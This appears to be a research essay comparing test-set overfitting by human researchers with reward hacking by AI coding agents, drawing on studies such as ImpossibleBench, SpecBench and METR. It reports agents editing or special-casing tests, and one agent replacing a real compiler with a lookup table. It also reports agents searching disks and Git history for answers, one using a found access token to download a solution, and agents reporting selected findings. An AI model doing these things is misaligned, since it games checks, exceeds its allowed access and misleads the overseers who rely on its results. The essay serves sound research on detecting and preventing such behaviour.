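On small problems, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench set, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, and GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, say which one, and not write code to fit it. GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect the models' performance on the original problems.

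On SWE-bench the effect was much weaker. Replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting set from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting the agent end the task by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human help worked better for some models. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

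METR had less success with instructions. In June 2025, it published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which includes a test, reproduced by Rogero, of different additions to a task's prompt. With the original prompt, the model cheated in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 70% with either "Please do not reward hack" or a paragraph explaining that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. It rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

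The differences between these figures mean little. The figures are all multiples of five, which suggests a small number of runs, and with twenty runs each, a rate of 80% would have a standard error of about nine points. They do support the finding that cheating stayed very common whatever the request.

The two sets of results are compatible. METR told the model only what not to do, while the successful instructions in ImpossibleBench also included what to do when it got stuck. A model that has learned from thousands of training problems that only passing is rewarded may need to be told that failing is acceptable.

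### What hidden tests catch

Models that fit their code to the tests they can see can be graded on tests they can't see. This works well against crude special-casing. *X-Coder* examined 700 of its trained model's solutions and found 60 with signs of cheating, of which 56 hard-coded the sample answers from the problem statement. Hidden tests rejected 59 of the 60 completely, and the last one passed because it also contained a correct general solution, so the cheating added almost nothing to the model's score.

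In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks, presumably because tests often specify details that the description omits. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. It also stopped them from tampering with the tests, but not from special-casing them or redefining comparisons.

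Training can reinforce wrong code even when the model cannot read the tests, because any attempt that passes them is rewarded. If the hidden tests for is_prime checked only 3, 5, 8 and 11, a function that returned True for odd numbers and False for even ones would pass them all, and training would reinforce it.

*EvilGenie* found code of this sort. It held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. One agent gave "heuristic solutions", in the benchmark's terminology, to about a fifth of the sound problems. Such a solution might solve small inputs correctly but return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually the answer. Three of these solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

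Honest attempts can also fail hidden tests. Of the fourteen submissions that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

The benchmark's language-model judges made fewer mistakes. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest submission and missed no known cheat. People reviewed the submissions that an automatic check had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so these figures could leave out a cheat that passed every check. The problems were also short. Zhong and colleagues gave language models the record of each agent's work and asked them to identify the cheats. The models caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. The cheats they missed included the one Opus 4.1 had justified as backward compatibility.

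Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests on much larger programs in SpecBench. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests that check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, and add no new requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. SpecBench measures the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

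Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, which reflects the worse runs, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme example, OpenAI's coding agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted code that looked up the answers. That code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

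Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program controlling the run kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table. This happened through selection alone, without any training of the model during the run.

Cases like this were rare. Far more often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, while acknowledging that such failures are not deliberate. Most people would call this database unfinished, so the gap is a poor measure of how often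 agents cheat, though it is a good measure of how far passing tests can overstate a program's quality.

Adding visible tests that combined features did not reliably narrow the gap. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. It barely moved on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents could not do the work even when they knew what the tests would check.

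### Looking for the answer

Hidden tests don't detect a model that copies the correct answer, because the copied code is right. Many coding tasks come from public projects in which a programmer has already fixed the bug. The model may be able to find the fix in the version history that Git stores alongside the code, or download it.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models would look for an answer when there was none to find. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later history from the files, blocked the network and made the code read-only, so a model could only study it and propose a fix. Eight models tried each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

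Nearly every model searched anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They looked through the version history for later changes, then through Git's internal storage for deleted ones, and then across the whole disk for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. While working on a bug in Linux's networking code, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark whose builders might have left the fix in the files. Opus 4.8 did almost none of this. Its only flagged action was checking which software packages were installed during a task about a build failure, which Gui regards as ordinary work.

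The models searched mostly on the harder tasks. None searched when asked to correct an email address in a copyright notice or add one missing label to an image format. This fits the training example, in which cheating gains the most where honest work fails. However, Gui measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varied between runs, which is a weak measure because a task that every run failed would show little variation, just as an easy task would.

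Some of these searches are easier to defend than others. A programmer fixing a bug in Linux might well check whether someone had already fixed it, so trying to download the current source is cheating only if the task forbids it. Searching the disk for hidden tests is harder to excuse. Gui thinks models learned to make such searches in training environments that did leak answers.

Developers now try to block these routes during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each submission in a separate environment, so that tampering with the original one has no effect, and removing later changes from the project's history. A language model then examines every submission that passes and gives no reward to those it judges to be hacks. In the example with eight attempts, the one cheat's reward would become 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. A cheat that the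 judge missed would still get its +0.875. Rogero notes that when the reward depends on a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, the model can learn to disguise that reasoning and go on cheating.

Models still cheat at the end of 2026, though on ordinary tasks the rates can be far below those on ImpossibleBench. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, used a language model to review 500 passes by its 375-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. The reviewing model flagged 24 passes (4.8%), all on 10 of the 89 tasks. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found a GitHub access token, located the task in the benchmark's public files and downloaded the solution.

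## The view that both are one failure of optimising a proxy

In SpecBench's compiler run, selecting on the visible tests was enough to replace a half-working compiler with a table of stored outputs. A research team that keeps the luckiest of fifty settings chooses in the same way, using test-set accuracy as the score. On the first view, both go wrong for the same reason:

1. Both processes select on a score.
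2. The score leaves out part of what people want.
3. Selection favours whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone intends it.
4. So the score drifts away from what people want, and drifts further as selection gets harder.

The table compares the two cases part by part.

| Component | Researchers and test sets | Coding models and unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The research team, or an automated search it runs | The training procedure |
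| Proxy | Accuracy on a fixed test set | Unit tests passed |
| Real goal | Accuracy on new data | Code that does what the task describes on every input |
| Selection step | Keep the version with the best score | Make high-scoring attempts more likely |
| How test information leaks | Through each score, and sometimes through published answers | Through the reward, and often through test files the model can read |
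| Source of pressure | Publication, rankings and sales | The reward formula and the number of attempts |
| Corrective | New test data, or less feedback, as in the Ladder | Hidden tests, locked test files and judges that read the code |

Some rows match better than others, and critics of this view concentrate on the poor matches.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a post about models that game their training, compares them to teachers who teach to the test and to scientists who publish weak papers because they must "publish or perish". The comparison with scientists concerns their careers rather than their test sets. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) comes closer by calling overfitting an instance of Goodhart's law. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation for models that game benchmarks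 and models that rewrite tests. Graders reduce complicated aims to simple scores, and training pushes models to exploit what those scores leave out.

Both failures have also occurred in a single system. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes the Automated Alignment Researcher, in which nine Claude agents search for better ways to train models. Some agents ran a method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best result, as a researcher might. Some ran the unit tests directly to get answers that the model they were training was supposed to produce. Both tricks raised the same score. Akhbari uses the term "overfitting tax" for the effect of the first kind of selection, where ranking more candidates makes it more likely that the top candidate's score is too high.

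### Is any proxy safe?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is rarely possible to drop the proxy and select on the real goal. Nobody can observe most goals directly or foresee every situation, and choosing consistently between options means ranking them, in effect by a single number. For example, a team can't test a classifier on every future photograph, and a grader can't run a program on every input.

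An incomplete score can still be harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "hackable" if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy score and lower the true one. In their notation, a policy π is a rule for choosing actions and J(π) is the average score it earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

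J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

One of their examples is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or leave it, because any plan with a higher reward leaves at least as many rooms clean. If the reward counted only the attic, it would be hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would earn more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

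The proxy that was safe becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the kitchen, it earns no reward and gives the owner 1 point. If it cleans only the attic, half the time, it earns a reward of 0.5 and gives the owner 0.5 points on average. The second policy has the higher reward but the lower value to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same holds when only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is not just a copy of the true reward.

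The theorem, which covers environments with finitely many states and actions, applies more directly to coding models than to researchers. A language model gives some probability to every program it could write, whereas a team comparing fifty settings chooses from a finite list. A safe proxy for that list exists in principle, but a test set of 1,000 images is unlikely to be one, because two similar settings can easily score in the wrong order by chance.

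The definition is also very strict, since one misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues say that the definition may be too strict and that hackability far from guarantees hacking. They cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five. The second step of the argument therefore shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is or whether optimisation will find it.

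### Selection without cheats

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a scientific community in which nobody cheats. Its 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. More careful work takes longer but produces fewer false positives. At each step one laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten laboratories picked at random, with occasional small changes.

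Their formulas show why careful laboratories publish less than careless ones. At the start of the simulations, each laboratory is careful. It detects 80% of true effects and wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses. It begins a study in about 63% of time steps, and 12.5% of its studies are positive. A laboratory that detects just as many true effects but makes the minimum effort begins a study at every step and wrongly confirms 67% of false hypotheses. It publishes almost nine times as many findings, and 88% of them are false, compared with 36% for the careful laboratory. In the simulations, effort fell and false discoveries rose without any laboratory deciding to lower its standards.

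Repeating other people's studies didn't stop the decline. Even when half of all studies were replications, and a failed replication took away a hundred times the credit that the original laboratory had gained from the finding, effort eventually fell to its minimum. In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath reported a coding error in a different set of runs, in which laboratories could change how often they replicated, but said that their conclusions stand. Registered reports, described in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, are a more promising remedy. A journal accepts a study's plan before anyone knows the result, so it cannot choose studies by their results. Choosing a model before running it once on the test set follows the same principle.

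Reinforcement learning does this copying more directly, with attempts in place of laboratories and reward in place of publications. The simulation matches test-set tuning less closely, because its journals reward positive results without checking them, whereas a test set is an imperfect check. The simulation also predicts a steady decline, but the most recent models lost the least accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images.

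Much simpler systems have found ways around their scores too. Skalse and colleagues list several early cases:

- In a boat-racing game, a trained agent went round in circles collecting bonus items and never followed the course.
- An evolutionary search was supposed to produce a circuit with its own oscillator. The winning circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead.
- A robot that was meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the model that scored it.

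None of these systems competed on a leaderboard, and the circuit could not have wanted anything. This is good evidence for the third step, but the cases are a collection of striking failures and don't show how often such searches go wrong.

John and colleagues extend the point to brains and institutions. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails, and soon people saw live rats without tails running through the city. Some residents bred rats for the money. Breeding rats took planning, but a proxy can also fail without any, as in addiction. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is. An addictive drug raises the signal directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking the drug, even though nothing in the brain is trying to game the signal.

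John and colleagues think that pressure on a proxy arises only if the score has consequences, such as pay or survival, and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal.

### Four ways for a score to fail

The fourth step, that harder selection widens the gap, depends on how the proxy and the goal are related. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

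The regressional effect is what happened to the team with fifty settings. The measured score M is the goal G plus random error:

M = G + error

The version with the highest M tends to have both a high G and a lucky error. If true accuracy and luck vary equally across the fifty versions, and both follow a normal curve, half of the winner's lead is luck on average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest of the four to beat, because anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can discount the winning score.

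Special-casing is an example of extremal Goodhart. Programmers trust unit tests because code written in good faith that handles 7 correctly usually handles 11 too. Training also explores programs that nobody would write in good faith, and for those programs, handling 7 correctly no longer suggests that they handle 11. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of a wind gauge that becomes unreliable in a storm that exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* regards this effect as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

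In the causal effect, someone acts on the score without improving the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's clearest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, and tampering with tests is the same act. Training on leaked answers is another example, since it raises the score without improving general ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious one. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to reward length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

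The adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include under it the "cobra effect", named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Companies that tested private versions on Chatbot Arena fit this description well, because the ranking gave them a reason to seek high scores by any route the site allowed. Whether a coding model fits depends on whether it has goals. The 2022 work on reward models set this effect aside because its models were too weak to manipulate a grader actively. Models like o3, whose code changed the rule for equality partway through a test, are no longer too weak.

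Both failures therefore fall under Goodhart's law, but mostly under different headings, and not everyone accepts that the headings belong together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition would have to be very broad to include it. If so, ordinary test-set tuning is not a case of Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote about statistical regularities that collapse under pressure, and no regularity collapses when a team picks the luckiest of fifty settings. The version with the highest score is still the best bet, though it is not as good as its score suggests.

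*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses the same equation, M = G + error, and shows that the distribution of the errors determines whether the highest score is still the best choice. If the errors follow a normal curve, extreme ones are so rare that selection does little harm. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, then among the highest scores a higher M goes with a lower G.

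This fits the evidence from both cases. On a test set of 1,000 images, the error in a score due to luck is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The score of a program that special-cases its tests can be off by nearly the whole scale. In the compiler run, the version that did better on the visible tests passed none of the hidden ones. One equation can describe both failures, but the harm depends on a feature of the errors that differs greatly between the two cases.

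### Effort moves to what the score measures

In a related theory about pay, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A teacher whose salary depends on exam results will spend less time on anything the exam leaves out.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. The quality of a piece of work has N parts, of which the grader measures only K. The AI system has a limited amount of effort to divide among them. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the grader drives its behaviour, as opposed to the developers' real aims. If w is the weight that developers give to one part and r is the grader's weight, the system acts as if the weights were

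- λr + (1 − λ)w for a part the grader measures
- (1 − λ)w for a part it doesn't measure

Suppose there are two parts, passing the visible tests and working on other inputs, and that w and r are both 1. The weights are then 1 for the visible tests and 1 − λ for other inputs. If quality grows as the square root of effort, so that each extra unit of effort helps less than the last, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights.

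| λ | Effort on visible tests | Effort on other inputs | Loss in total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above 0, the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured part and usually puts in less. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", which is stronger than the proof justifies. Some distortion is inevitable in the model, but at a λ of 0.1 the loss is about 0.1%, which most developers would accept. The proof is also more about neglect than fakery, and it assumes that the system cannot affect its own evaluation, so it does not cover test tampering. For systems that can degrade their evaluation, Wang and Huang offer only conjectures.

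They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an AI system can use, because tools can fail in combination. If each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check, ten tools require 55 checks and twenty require 210. Unless the testing budget grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of the work that is checked will shrink towards zero. SpecBench's results partly support this, since many of its programs had features that worked separately but failed together. But adding visible tests of those combinations did not reliably help, though it should have if missing measurements were the whole problem.

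You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, use nearly the same model for researchers. A researcher puts a share e of their effort into claims that would survive careful checking, and the rest into cheap signals of quality, such as marginal benchmark tuning. The payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

Here f(e) is the return on sound work, q is the chance that reviewers check a paper properly, and γ is the rate of return on easily produced signals when they don't. The researcher does best where the next bit of sound work returns as much as the next bit of tuning, (1 − q)γ. If even the first bit of sound work returns no more than tuning, e falls to zero.

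In both models, better checking moves effort back to the real goal. This is the closest anyone has come to describing both failures with one equation. But both papers leave the measurements to future work, so they show that one theory can describe both failures, not that it describes either accurately.

### A law that covers everything

John and colleagues worried that "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing". Their examples of proxy failure include body counts in the Vietnam War, search-engine rankings and the plumage of peacocks. A single law that covers all of these may explain very little about any of them, just as gravity is part of every plane crash but doesn't explain why a particular plane crashed.

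They also say that pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail, because other forces can counteract the pressure. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. A defender can credit those forces when a decade of tuning barely inflates ImageNet scores, and blame the pressure when cheating takes over a training run. To make the theory predictive, its defenders would have to say in advance which outcome they expect.

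This view can explain why the two cases differ in severity by using John and colleagues' second condition, that there are ways to raise the score without serving the goal. A researcher who sees only test scores has essentially one such way, luck, which raises the score only a little under ordinary tuning on a large test set. A coding model that can read and edit its tests has many, and some of them produce a perfect score. The theory therefore predicts slight inflation for the researcher and possibly severe inflation for the model, which is what experiments have found.

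It also predicts what should happen when the available routes to a high score change, which a law that applied equally to everything could not do. Models trained on the test answers should be able to reach nearly perfect scores, and every model did in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues. Coding models that cannot see the tests should cheat much less, and in ImpossibleBench hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero.

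John and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, which helps in choosing a remedy. In "open" failure the proxy was poor from the start, while in "closed" failure optimisation makes it worse. A unit test that checks for the wrong answer is an open failure, and someone can fix it before training begins. Special-casing is a closed failure. The test may have been good for judging human programmers, but further training against it makes the problem worse.

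This reply keeps the theory from being empty, but the general law, that a score will drift from its goal if there is a way for it to do so, predicts little by itself. Most of the predictions come from the list of ways a score can drift, which is short for researchers who see only scores and long for coding models that can open the test files.

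## The view that the resemblance is superficial

The second view is that the two failures have little in common, even though Goodhart's law covers both. A misprint and a forged signature both leave something false on a page, but nobody looks for a common cause. On this view, test tuning and special-casing are alike only in that loose sense. They differ in how much information about the test reaches the researchers or models, what they do with it, whether they know they are doing something wrong, how long the process takes, and how much of the result still works.

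### How much of the test gets through

A researcher who sees only scores learns very little about any single item. The answers to 10,000 yes-or-no items take 10,000 bits of information, one per item. A score on those items has only 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 13 bits. By contrast, the model that wrote the seven-only is_prime could read the one answer it needed.

Very little information about the test set may end up in the finished model, however many scores researchers look at. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine an expert who knows everything about machine learning up to the day the test set appeared and nothing after it, and ask how many bits this expert would need to reproduce a modern result. The expert needs only the names of older techniques but a full explanation of newer ones, since those may have become popular only because they did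 well on that test set. Batch normalisation, a technique for stabilising training that came after the ImageNet test set, takes about 100 bits to explain.

Arora and Zhang described ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, in 426 to 1,032 bits. The figure depends on how they counted English words and on whether they assumed that the expert reading the description already knew the design of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Each of the 50,000 test images has one of 1,000 possible labels, so listing all the labels would take about 500,000 bits, and a description as short as theirs can't contain many of them.

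The compression explanation of why reusing a benchmark is often harmless is that short recipes limit overfitting. Recipes of k bits can describe at most 2^k models, so the error bound has to cover only those models, however many researchers tried. For a test set of n images, the bound on the gap between test error and true error is roughly √(k/n), times a small constant. ResNet-152 left the right label out of its top five guesses on 4.49% of the test images. With 95% confidence, its true error is below 7.39% using the lowest count of bits in its recipe and below 9.49% using the highest. This guarantee is loose, but the bound that counts every possible reaction to every score often guarantees nothing.

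However, the amount that leaks depends on the scoring system as well as on who is taking the test. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) worked out test answers from scores alone. The contest used log-loss, which adds a penalty of −ln(p) for each item, where p is the probability the entrant gave the correct answer. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and you give "yes" a probability of 0.6 on one item, 0.9 on a second and 0.5 on all the others. The others add a known amount. The first two add 0.62 if both answers are yes, 1.02 if only the second is, 2.81 if only the first is and 3.22 if neither is, so a single score reveals both answers. Whitehill repeated this on small batches of items and reached a perfect score in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest, ranking fourth of 848.

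A coding model is also in the researcher's usual position if its grader runs hidden tests and returns only pass or fail, because each attempt then gives it one bit of information.

### Choosing and faking

The team with fifty settings trained fifty real classifiers and reported the one with the luckiest score, without faking anything. But the seven-only is_prime contains no method for recognising primes, so it can't be described as a lucky attempt at the task.

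*The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding models, separating wrong programs that pass because the tests check too little from those that pass because the agent exploited leaked information, for instance by finding the original fix on the internet.

But people fake results too. SPEC (2023), which runs standard speed tests for computers, ruled against a compiler that used prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data to speed up that benchmark, with a trick that was of little use elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, the compiler was Intel's and a notice of the ruling now appears on more than 2,600 results. In a Kaggle contest about pet adoption, the winning team obtained test answers and hid them in its code in encoded form. Vice reported that the team used only some of them, to keep its score believable. Another contestant found them nine months later,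 while helping the organiser put the winning entries to use.

Models can also mislead through selective reporting alone. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI agents simulated data in which nothing had any effect, and asked for a compelling finding. A sound statistical test would find a significant result in such data 5% of the time, but the agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time. An agent can do this without inventing any numbers, by trying several analyses and reporting one that came out well.

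Choosing and faking are different acts, and an investigator should look for them in different ways. But people and models have each done both, so this difference does not distinguish researchers from models.

### Knowing better

METR and ImpossibleBench found that coding models often keep cheating after being told not to. Researchers, by contrast, do much of their tuning on test sets openly.

Prasad and colleagues have some of the best evidence that models know when they are exploiting a shortcut. In one task, each row of the public test set came from a source, such as a person or a device, that also appeared in the training data. An agent could look up the source's past values instead of learning to predict new ones, which worked on the public test set but failed on new sources. Across three tasks and seven agents, language-model judges classed 60.2% of runs as reward hacking under the ordinary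 prompt, and 54.0% when the prompt warned against such shortcuts. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges called hacks showed that the agent had recognised the shortcut.

A model can recognise a shortcut without judging it wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacked runs and questioned its validity in 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its validity in 35% of its hacked runs but submitted the result anyway. A human analyst told only to lower the test error might use the lookup in good faith, so the 54.0% is better evidence of misconduct than the 60.2%. The 54.0% may still include some runs without misconduct, because the judges could also count clean code as a hack if its score did not carry over to new data.

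Researchers also bear some blame, since they know the textbook rule and break it in public. Models can choose analyses based on their results while apparently trying not to. Gunsilius and colleagues reran agents on random parts of a dataset to see whether they made the same choices when the results changed. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but returned to its chosen analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

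Awareness matters a great deal for blame. It also affects which remedies work, because a warning doesn't help someone who already knows about the problem. But it does much less to explain why the score misleads, since training rewards a special-cased program with or without awareness.

### A decade or an hour

Any overfitting to ImageNet would have built up across a whole field. Arora and Zhang point out that tens of thousands of papers have used the dataset, and that each published model passes on a little information about the test set to models partly based on it. A coding agent, by contrast, can go from an honest first attempt to a table of stored answers in one run.

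This difference is shrinking as agents take over research. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes automated research as a new version of the test-reuse problem, with much more room to overfit because an agent can change its hypotheses, code and data in response to the same validation score. An experimenter can limit what the agent sees during the search, as the Ladder does, or let it search freely and test only its final choice on fresh data.

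*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a drift happening in under an hour. The agents had to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited, using an error-filled automatic transcript. Each agent could run up to 30 experiments and kept a change only if it improved the score. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did three runs each, and all six runs arrived at the same general method.

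After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead. Claude Code had stopped by then, but Codex carried on, for 30 experiments in one run, and cut its error to about a tenth of Claude Code's. It did this largely by storing the answers to particular recordings, which the instructions did not forbid. Its final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 stored verse numbers, though a few may be legitimate constants. Claude Code's programs contained none.

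In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that extra search steps did not close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and often widened it in the worst runs.

### What still works afterwards

The most important of the five differences, for anyone who has to use the product, is whether it works on new inputs. A classifier tuned to the test set still works on new data and usually keeps its place in the ranking, while the is_prime function written only for seven and the compiler that returns stored outputs are useless on new inputs.

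Gaming a test doesn't always produce a useless program, and selecting the best result doesn't always produce a useful one. Codex added stored verse numbers to a general method, so those programs could probably still handle other recordings. Selection can leave nothing of value when the candidates are worthless. For example, the luckiest of fifty analyses of pure noise is a false finding. ImageNet researchers were mostly choosing among classifiers that worked, so even a lucky winner was usually a working classifier, and this protected them at least as much as their honesty did.

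### An AI agent in the researcher's seat

Most of these comparisons are between people working under one set of conditions and models working under another. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, instead gave one kind of AI agent the researcher's job and varied the conditions to test the compression explanation. Agents suit this test well because an experimenter can start a fresh one whose only information about the previous run is what its prompt contains.

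An "explorer" agent, running on Claude Opus, edits a training program, trains a model, gets the model's score on a validation set and decides what to try next. Its neutral prompt tells it to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. It cannot open the validation data. The experimenters use a separate set of examples, the holdout, to check whether its gains are real. They record a checkpoint each time the explorer beats its previous best score.

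The first bottleneck limits the information that comes out of the search. Another agent reads the explorer's records and writes a summary of at most 64 or 32 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). A fresh agent gets this summary and the training data, but no validation data, and tries to build a model as good as the explorer's. A typical summary for CIFAR-10 gives the type of network, the sizes of its layers and a few training settings. Gains that depend on quirks of the validation set should disappear, because the summary is too short to describe them.

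Fresh agents kept nearly all of the explorer's gains. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the fresh agent's validation score was within 5% of the explorer's or better, even with a summary of only 32 tokens. The three exceptions were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out too much detail. Fresh agents without a summary did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the summaries contributed to the gains.

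The second bottleneck restricts what goes into the search. Instead of a score, the explorer gets one bit of feedback on each model, indicating whether it beat the previous best. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which still shows a score when an entrant improves. On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as those that saw full scores, or slightly better.

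One-bit feedback also makes the possible error easy to calculate. Say the explorer may submit T models. The first always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement, the only thing it has learned from the validation set is where the other j − 1 improvements fell among the remaining T − 1 submissions. The number of ways this can happen is

N = (T − 1)! / ( (j − 1)! × (T − j)! )

N then takes the place of k in the bound for models chosen in advance, so ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

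Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. Splitting a total risk of 5% equally among the seven improvements makes δ 0.05/7. With 5,000 validation examples, ε is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement, where N is 1, and 4.7 points at the seventh, where N is about 14 million. If the explorer saw all 50 scores in full, the general bound for adaptive reuse would be about 21 points. A sharper formula for classification tasks lowered the actual bounds to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The differences between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points, and all fell within these bounds.

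Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorer overfit. They let it open the validation data, told it that its only objective was to maximise the validation score, and on some tasks made overfitting easier in other ways.

| Dataset | Task | Validation examples, ordinary runs | Validation examples, overfitting runs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | None |
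| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene readings | 20,000 | 1,000 | 8% of labels randomised |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a sentence is positive or negative | 20,000 | 5,000 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify tiny pictures | 5,000 | 200 | 10% of labels randomised |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 25,000 | 500 | 100 classes instead of 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from pictures | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |
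| HH-RLHF | Predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 million tokens | None |

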